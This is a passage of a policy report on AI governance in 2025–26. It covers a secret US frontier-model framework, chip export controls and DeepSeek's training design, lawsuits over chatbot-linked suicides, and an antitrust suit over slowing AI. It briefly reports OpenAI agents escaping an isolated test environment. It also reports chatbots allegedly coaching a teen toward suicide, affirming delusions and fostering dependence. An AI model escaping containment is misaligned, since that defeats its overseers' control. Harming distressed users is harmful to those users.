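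### A voluntary framework that nobody has published

The White House had started building a formal process before either dispute. President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released its models. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified benchmark. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing through this process.

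Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). If it does stop them, the UK AI Security Institute could lose the early access that let it find flaws in Claude and ChatGPT.

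Critics argue that the framework, the export controls and the GPT-5.6 request add up to a licensing system. The Center for American Progress makes this argument in an article also by Conner, while conceding that no single step creates such a system. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank from the other side of politics, published much the same argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026), whose author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

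The White House's reply is formally correct, because a developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in the order. But when a member of Congress asked Kessler at the July hearing how the government could make the next developer come forward, he largely conceded the critics' point. He said that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer bypassed the order's process, and that the industry was now aware of this. A developer's lawyers would be reckless to advise skipping a voluntary process if doing so might lead to a letter like the one Anthropic received.

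The US system therefore works like licensing but lacks the usual protections for applicants, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or demand changes to what models say as a condition of release. It doesn't report that either has happened. The secrecy is also bad for safety, because developers can't design safeguards to meet a threshold they haven't seen.

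Many of the critics want the government to have this kind of power, but with rules. In an essay published days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment shows unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step that BIS could take itself. It could publish a control that names the technical thresholds of concern, so that every developer would know in advance when its models might be restricted.

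OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra to the public in stages too, starting on 3 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). It gave some organisations access first and reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a programme that supports defenders (ITmedia NEWS, *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開*, 2026). This resembles the GPT-5.6 release, but no government request is publicly known. OpenAI also had its own reason for caution, because Astra was the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level on its scale. The staged release is therefore a timed change at most. Because is-informed letters are confidential and the framework's terms are secret, the public may never learn whether government pressure caused the next developer to delay a model.

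## How have chip export controls changed the way Chinese developers build models?

US chip controls have made Chinese developers train on fewer chips, with slower links between them. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has confirmed this in its engineering papers. The controls have probably also helped move some developers to Huawei's chips. But much of the efficiency work that people credit to the controls would save money on any chip, and Chinese companies have obtained a lot of restricted hardware anyway. There is no public evidence that the controls changed how Chinese developers test their models or what safeguards they add.

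### What the controls limit

The order against Anthropic in June 2026 restricted finished models. BIS has spent much longer restricting the chips developers need to build them, and its rules have targeted three chip properties.

Processing power is the number of calculations a chip can do per second. Chip-to-chip bandwidth is the amount of data it can exchange with other chips per second, which matters because developers spread a large model over thousands of chips that have to combine their results repeatedly. Memory matters most when a company runs a finished model, because the chip rereads the model's weights for each new piece of text it produces, and slow memory leaves the processor idle.

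*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts" since October 2022.

| Date | US action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that are above set limits on both processing power and chip-to-chip bandwidth | Nvidia sells China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links |
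| October 2023 | BIS drops the bandwidth test and looks at processing power, in total and per unit of chip area | The H800 needs a licence; Nvidia designs the H20, with far less processing power but fast memory |
| December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip | Chinese chip makers lose their main legal source |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The new administration announces in May that it won't enforce the rule |
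| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | Sales stop until the administration relents that summer |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the stronger H200, with 25% going to the government | BIS approves many sales, but few chips arrive at first |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Existing providers get 90 days to obtain one |

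Sales of approved chips have nearly stopped, though the US still permits them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that BIS granted between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the approved chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

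Much of the reason was that Beijing required its own import licences. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

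Officials in Washington also pursued conflicting policies. Kessler reportedly pushed his staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections (Stanciuc, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, 2026). The November rule tightened controls instead, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

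### How DeepSeek designed V3 around its chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the hardware shaped the design.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Another expert handles every token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, which saves a lot of computation. But the experts are on different chips, so the chips must send every token to its experts and collect the results in each of these layers.

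DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over eight machines with eight chips each. Chips in the same machine communicate over a link called NVLink. Nvidia had cut NVLink's bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s) "for regulatory compliance", as Zhao and colleagues put it. That left 200 GB/s in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. Chips in different machines communicate over a slower network called InfiniBand, which gave each chip a nominal 50 GB/s, of which about 40 was usable.

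If a token's eight experts are on eight different machines and one copy takes time *t* to cross InfiniBand, sending all eight copies takes 8*t*. When several experts share a machine, the token can cross InfiniBand once, and NVLink can then pass it to each of them. DeepSeek limited every token to four machines, which caps the time at 4*t*. This changed the model as well as how it ran, because the router sometimes can't use an expert it would otherwise have chosen.

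Even with this limit, communication would have taken about as long as calculation. DeepSeek dealt with that by overlapping the two, so that a chip calculates for one batch of text while it exchanges data for another. Its method, DualPipe, also reduces the time chips spend waiting for one another. Developers often train a model as a pipeline, in which each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. The idle time in a standard pipeline and in DualPipe is:

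standard: (*P* − 1) × (*F* + *B*)

DualPipe: (*P*/2 − 1) × (*O* + *B* − 3*W*)

*P* is the number of stages in the pipeline. *F* is the time for a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and *B* is the time for a backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights. *W* is the time for the part of the backward pass that deals with the weights, and *O* is the time for a forward and a backward pass run together. V3 had 16 stages. If *F* and *W* are 1 and *B* is 2, and if overlapping saves nothing so that *O* is 3, the idle time falls from 45 units to 14, but each chip has to hold two copies of its share of the weights.

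DeepSeek also used lower-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in fewer bits and therefore less exactly. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, but V3 did most of its heavy multiplication in 8 bits, which in theory doubles the speed. The smaller numbers also halved the data that chips sent when passing tokens to experts.

Rounding errors can build up in 8-bit training. In one early test, the H800's 8-bit multiplication had a maximum error of nearly 2%, because the chip kept only about 14 bits while adding up the results. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 numbers. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

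V3's full training took 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek valued these at $5.6 million, leaving out its earlier research and experiments.

### Which choices did the controls force?

The four-machine limit probably wasn't a response to the controls. It saves traffic on InfiniBand, whereas Nvidia slowed NVLink. InfiniBand would have been the bottleneck even with NVLink at full speed. DeepSeek calculated that the slower NVLink could still pass a token to 3.2 experts per machine without causing delays, or about 13 across four machines, and V3 needed only eight. At full speed, the same arithmetic gives about 29, which would only have added spare capacity.

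DualPipe and 8-bit training would be useful on unrestricted chips too. DeepSeek reported that DualPipe is more efficient even without a heavy communication load. The controls never reduced the H800's 8-bit speed, and the rounding problem affects Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including the unrestricted H100. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, and its next generation of chips included built-in support for a form of scaling much like the one DeepSeek had developed. Google researchers had published a large mixture-of-experts model, GShard, before the chip controls began.

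The clearest effect of the slower link is that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training. This method splits the calculations within a layer across several chips, which must then exchange partial results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided it because it was inefficient with limited NVLink bandwidth. The earlier report gives a second reason, that savings on memory had made this "costly" method unnecessary. Both can be true, and the slower link certainly made the method less attractive.

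The number of chips probably mattered more. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" it installed just over two thousand. With eight times as many, it could have trained a larger model or run far more experiments. The explanation is plausible, even though blaming regulation makes the engineers' results look more impressive. It appears as an aside in a technical discussion of network design, and it fits what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024, that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

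The size of the cluster and the avoidance of tensor parallelism can therefore be traced to the export controls, and they affect training more deeply than the classifier Anthropic added in June 2026. The controls may also have affected how hard DeepSeek worked on efficiency in general. A developer with plenty of chips also benefits from DualPipe, but using more chips is easier.

### The move to Huawei

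DeepSeek now runs one of its models partly on Huawei's Ascend chips. In October 2026 it published its software for serving models to users, which supports both Nvidia and Huawei hardware (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). In December it added the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

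According to DeepSeek figures reported in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026), users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of an answer and then received 138 tokens a second, with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens. That is fast, but the system reused stored results for 97.2% of the input, according to *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (科技日报 [Science and Technology Daily], 2026). If DeepSeek measured that share in tokens, the chips had to process an average of fewer than 3,000 new tokens per prompt.

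Developers can also switch to new hardware more easily for running a finished model than for training one. The weights no longer change, so engineers can tune the software closely to a particular chip. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told the newspaper that moving this work to domestic chips could free high-end chips for developing the next frontier models. By his account, Huawei's chips supplement DeepSeek's Nvidia chips rather than replace them.

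Training on Chinese chips has gone less smoothly. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of an earlier DeepSeek model. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The delivery company Meituan, however, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim alongside leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's hardware.

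Chip supply is a bigger limit than software. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI traces Huawei's low output mainly to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the US has restricted since December 2024. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But it expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by then, which would leave Huawei's total computing power at around a hundredth of Nvidia's.

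Chinese developers describe the shortage in similar terms. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that industry leaders were playing down expectations of overtaking American companies. That month, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Developers who want more chips have a reason to complain, but Lin was also admitting a weakness in front of competitors.

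The US controls are only one cause of the move to Huawei. Since December 2025 Washington has been willing to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, but Beijing has refused most of them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, who thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. Beijing had been trying to build that industry long before 2022, but the controls gave it a strong reason to want it and so affected the timing of the move.

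### Smuggled, rented and stockpiled chips

If Chinese developers could easily get restricted chips, the controls would explain little about how they build models. Many can clearly get some. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be around a million chips, or nearly 500 times the number DeepSeek used for V3.

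Technopolis News goes further and reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. It doesn't describe the signs, so the claim warrants some caution. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it cites, thinks the training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

Until November 2026, renting chips abroad was the simplest way around the controls. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that there were no limits on how much computing Chinese customers could rent, even on newer chips that Nvidia could not ship to China. It adds that cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how far companies are getting around its rules unless providers have to identify their customers.

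A revenue forecast indirectly suggests that the amount is large. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, whereas Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. Some of the forecast loss may come from customers with no link to China, because the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

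The new rule requires a licence for any data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing. The threshold equals about 760 H800s by Nvidia's published speeds, just over a third of the cluster that trained V3. Data centres already above it have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If the rule works, developers that trained abroad will have to train smaller models, use Huawei's chips or find another way around the controls.

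Stockpiles delay the effect of a new control. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first rules in 2022. Nvidia could also sell the H800 to China until the US restricted it in October 2023. DeepSeek released its V3 model 14 months later, but it may well have bought all of the model's chips legally before the restriction.

Chinese developers can get around the controls by smuggling or renting chips, but those chips cost more or carry risks that an American developer doesn't face. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make domestically until at least 2028. Despite the controls, Chinese developers have probably obtained enough computing power to stay near the frontier, but too little to work the way OpenAI or Google does.

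### Is there any effect on safety practice?

The chip rules don't require developers to do anything about safety. BIS asks who will receive the chips and how they will use them, and a Chinese company can't get a licence by testing its models more carefully or adding safeguards.

DeepSeek's report on V3 has sections on architecture, infrastructure, training and evaluation, but none on safety. Export controls are a poor explanation for this omission, because basic safety tests need very little computing compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train V3, and the report doesn't link the omission to a chip shortage. A team as stretched as Lin's might well run fewer tests, but neither Lin nor DeepSeek is known to have said that this happened.

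The controls could affect safety more by encouraging Chinese developers to publish their models' weights. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, suggests that limits on computing may have contributed to the recent boom in open releases. A developer with too few chips to serve the world can still win users if other companies run its model. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't add a classifier later as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But Meta and the French company Mistral have published weights without facing chip controls, and giving a model away is good marketing for a newcomer in any country.

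The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, judging by DeepSeek's small cluster and the delay in training on Huawei chips. The usual safety argument for the controls is that this slowdown could leave more time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. But DeepSeek also published many of the methods it used to cope, so developers everywhere can now train capable models more cheaply. The move to Huawei also weakens later attempts to attach safety conditions to American chips, because developers that no longer need the chips can ignore the conditions.

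## Have lawsuits by users and families changed chatbots?

Lawsuits by bereaved families have probably helped to change chatbots, though neither of the two main defendants has said so. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s a year after a mother sued it. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and released the new version within six weeks of a similar suit. Regulators, lawmakers and journalists were pressing both companies in the same months, so for most of these changes, timing is the only evidence that the lawsuits played a part. No jury appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot's maker is liable for a user's death.

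### How a suit creates pressure before a verdict

Families suing over chatbots usually bring several claims. To win on negligence, they must show that the company was careless, but strict product liability requires only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. One family suing OpenAI argues that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

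A company normally tries to end such a suit early with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the law would then allow the suit. If the company loses the motion, the case moves to discovery, where the plaintiff can demand internal emails and test results and question employees under oath. This evidence can badly damage the company if it shows that staff warned of a danger before release.

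After discovery, companies risk facing a jury that may sympathise with a grieving parent. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that state courts in New Mexico and California delivered verdicts against social media companies in March 2026 over harm to minors. Those verdicts came too late to explain the chatbot changes of 2025, but they give AI companies more reason to settle now.

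A settlement usually ends the case without a ruling or an admission of fault. But it doesn't stop other families from suing, so a company that expects more claims has a reason to change the product as well as pay.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long and sometimes sexualised conversations on Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. Character.AI is not a frontier developer, but she also sued Google, which is. Google had just rehired the app's founders and licensed some of its technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

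On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Engineers could hardly have built these in a day, so either the company knew the suit or the press coverage was coming, or it had already planned the changes.

Character.AI mainly argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this defence so early in the case, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech. She allowed most of the case to continue, including the product-liability claims where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in a conversation. Her ruling was preliminary and didn't bind other courts, but it showed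 other families that a judge might treat a chatbot as a product.

Five months later, on 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until that date it would limit them, first to two hours a day and later to less. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company expected to lose about 10% of its 20 million users. The reversal was abrupt, as the company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had told Wired in August that his six-year-old daughter loved the app.

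Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, Texas and New York. The filings contain no admission of liability, and the companies did not disclose the terms (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Any promise about product design would therefore be secret. The judge then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). As a result, no appeal court reviewed the judge's decision on speech.

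### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as his "suicide coach". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they pointed out that OpenAI could block users who asked for copyrighted material but had chosen not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. That comparison helps a plaintiff because it suggests a safer design was already available.

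OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a November filing covered by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Neither point rules out the family's account, since a chatbot can recommend help many times and still give a harmful answer. But the family has to prove causation even under strict liability, and his history will make that harder.

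On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls and said that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The parental controls arrived at the end of September and let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

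### What the retraining achieved

OpenAI made a deeper change on 3 October, when it replaced ChatGPT's default model with a retrained version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in such conversations, checked them with outside clinicians, and used them in post-training. The new model learned, for example, to encourage contact with real people when a user said they preferred talking to an AI, and to avoid affirming delusions. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice.

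OpenAI measured the results in three ways:

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in faulty responses in real use, against GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses as judged by clinicians, against the older GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Share of acceptable responses on hard automated tests, August GPT-5 to new model | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

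The clinicians' ratings are probably the most useful, because they come from people outside the company and cover GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the suits. They also show the smallest gains. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The automated tests likely exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly. The old model was therefore bound to score poorly, and almost any new model would look better. All three measures also depend on OpenAI's own definition of a good response, and none shows whether fewer people came to harm.

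OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a small failure rate matters. It published that figure while families were suing it, so fear of litigation did not stop it from measuring the problem or telling the public.

OpenAI made another round of changes in May 2026, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model now writes short notes, called safety summaries, when a conversation suggests a serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time, so a question that looks harmless in a new chat may get a more careful answer. In internal tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases where the user might hurt someone else.

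### What else was pressing the companies?

| Date | Lawsuits | Regulators, lawmakers and press | Product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Wide news coverage | Character.AI restricts sexual chats with minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Texas attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI announces parental controls |
| May 2025 | Garcia's suit survives a motion to dismiss | | |
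| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | Reuters reports that Meta's rules let chatbots flirt with children; 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | OpenAI lists planned safeguards |
| September 2025 | | California and Delaware attorneys general question OpenAI; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into seven companies; Garcia and Adam Raine's father testify to the Senate | OpenAI adds parental controls |
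| October 2025 | | California passes a companion-chatbot law; senators propose banning AI companions for minors | OpenAI retrains its default model; Character.AI announces its ban |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle | California's law takes effect | |

Character.AI said it decided to ban minors after "recent news reports raising questions", questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. Dupré points out in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the company's blog post never mentioned the lawsuits, and Anand declined to discuss them. The company's account therefore links the ban at least partly to regulators, but only the timing links it to the lawsuits.

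We can't infer much from the company's silence about the suits, because it had good legal reasons not to link its product changes to them. A federal evidence rule generally stops plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove that the original product was defective, but they might still be able to use a statement that admitted fault. OpenAI has to be even more careful. California's Supreme Court held in 1974 that the state's version of the rule does not cover strict-liability claims, so the Raines may be able to use the fixes themselves as evidence.

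Pressure from regulators doesn't fully explain the ban either. The FTC had asked for information but had not ordered any changes. California's law requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks, but it lets minors keep chatting. Character.AI's ban went much further. Fear of more lawsuits would explain why, since a company without teenage users is less likely to face another claim like Garcia's. The Senate proposal, announced a day before the ban, is another possible reason. The law firm MoFo (2025) thought the timing pointed to the lawsuits.

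The suits also created some of the pressure from outside the courts. Garcia campaigned for California's law, and many of the news reports began with her complaint. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), an executive at Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, described "government probes and public outcry generated by the litigation". The ban would probably have come later or been weaker if no family had sued.

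OpenAI's parental controls are a similar case. The company announced them a week after the Raines sued, but Meta was introducing parental controls for its AI characters at around the same time, though it faced no comparable suit over its chatbots. Meta did have other reasons to worry about liability, because thousands of plaintiffs were suing it over social media. Still, the comparison suggests that press reports and regulators could have been enough to bring about OpenAI's controls without the lawsuit.

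OpenAI had started the retraining before the Raines sued. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that the company was already working to make GPT-5 safer for people in distress when it launched the model. The launch was on 7 August, 19 days before the suit. The suit may have made the retraining faster or more thorough, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware also had unusual power over OpenAI that autumn, because it needed their cooperation to restructure its business.

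### Do the changes go far enough?

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Garcia and other families, called Character.AI's ban a good first step but argued that it "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", since adults can also become dependent on a chatbot. Her co-counsel Matthew Bergman was much more positive, saying it was the only time in 30 years of litigation that he had seen a company take responsibility in this way.

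Jain is right about Character.AI, which left its chatbots much the same for adults. Her objection applies less to OpenAI, whose retrained model also serves adults and now discourages heavy emotional reliance, even though that could reduce how much people use it. But the plaintiffs suing OpenAI also object to ChatGPT's memory for personal details, its human-like manner and its constant availability. The retraining removed none of these features, which are a large part of what people like about the product. In the same month as the retraining, OpenAI confirmed that it planned to let adults generate erotic content, according to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's Policy Changes to Protect Younger and Vulnerable Users*.

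An age limit also works only if the company can tell who is under age. Character.AI said it would use an in-house tool that analyses people's chats and connected accounts. The campaign group ParentsTogether complained that enforcement was unclear, and there seems to be no independent figure for how many teenagers still get through. Separately, Jain warned in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) that suddenly cutting off dependent teenagers might itself hurt them.

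Others think courts are the wrong place to settle these questions. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted by JURIST, argues that judges can't know enough to weigh all the effects of strict liability, which could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. The concern is fair here, because courts see only the conversations that ended in a death, not those that helped someone. A company's lawyers might think it safest for its chatbot to refuse to discuss suicide at all. So far OpenAI has mostly trained its models to keep talking and suggest help, which seems better for users.

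### Where the cases against OpenAI stand

In February 2026, a judge grouped twelve California suits against OpenAI and paused them until a new judge could take over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping. The Raines, who had sued months before most of the others and so had the most to lose from a delay, opposed it. By August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still appointing lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

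Grouping the cases may increase the pressure later, because the families can share documents and one ruling can affect all of them. Tech Justice Law (2026), Jain's organisation, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expects them to join the group.

OpenAI is fighting in federal court too. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that one court let a suit over a murder-suicide continue. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, so the court in that case may answer the question Judge Conway left open.

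State governments have now sued too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they weren't. As evidence, the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

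Besides distressed users, the states' complaints address the risk of AI agents acting against their users' intentions, and they quote OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If courts accept these arguments, developers may have to treat their safety promises as binding. They may also promise and admit less, which would leave outsiders knowing less about dangerous models.

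### A lawsuit against slowing down

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. They want to represent paying US users of the four companies' chatbots.

Antitrust law lets a company slow its own work but restricts agreements between competitors to do so. The subscribers argue that if the main rivals agree to improve their models more slowly than competition would require, customers get less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

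The subscribers' main evidence is that on 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The suit also cites a July statement in which senior employees at several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But those employees were asking governments to support a global effort, a kind of request the subscribers say they accept.

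Publicly agreeing with an essay may not amount to making a deal, since each company could praise the idea and still release models as fast as it liked. The subscribers would have to show that the companies made a deal and that it made their subscriptions worth less. Both look difficult to prove.

A binding agreement would be much easier to challenge, even if the companies made it for good reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A court might reject the same defense from developers that agreed to limit training for safety.

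The companies did not immediately comment on the antitrust suit, but two of their leaders had already differed on the legal risk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman said the work could begin without an exemption or new legislation. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, which makes a waiver less likely.

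The suit has had no visible effect on safety cooperation so far, and none of the four companies is known to have abandoned joint work because of it. OpenAI paused some training later in September after its agents escaped an isolated test environment, but it made that decision alone, which the subscribers' theory allows. Anthropic's work with Google and others on a severity scale for jailbreaks would also be hard to challenge, because it doesn't limit anyone's output. An agreement on shared limits to training or release would be most at risk. Developers may avoid signing one for fear of antitrust law, but Amodei was worried about that law before the subscribers sued.

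## Have copyright cases changed what models are trained on?

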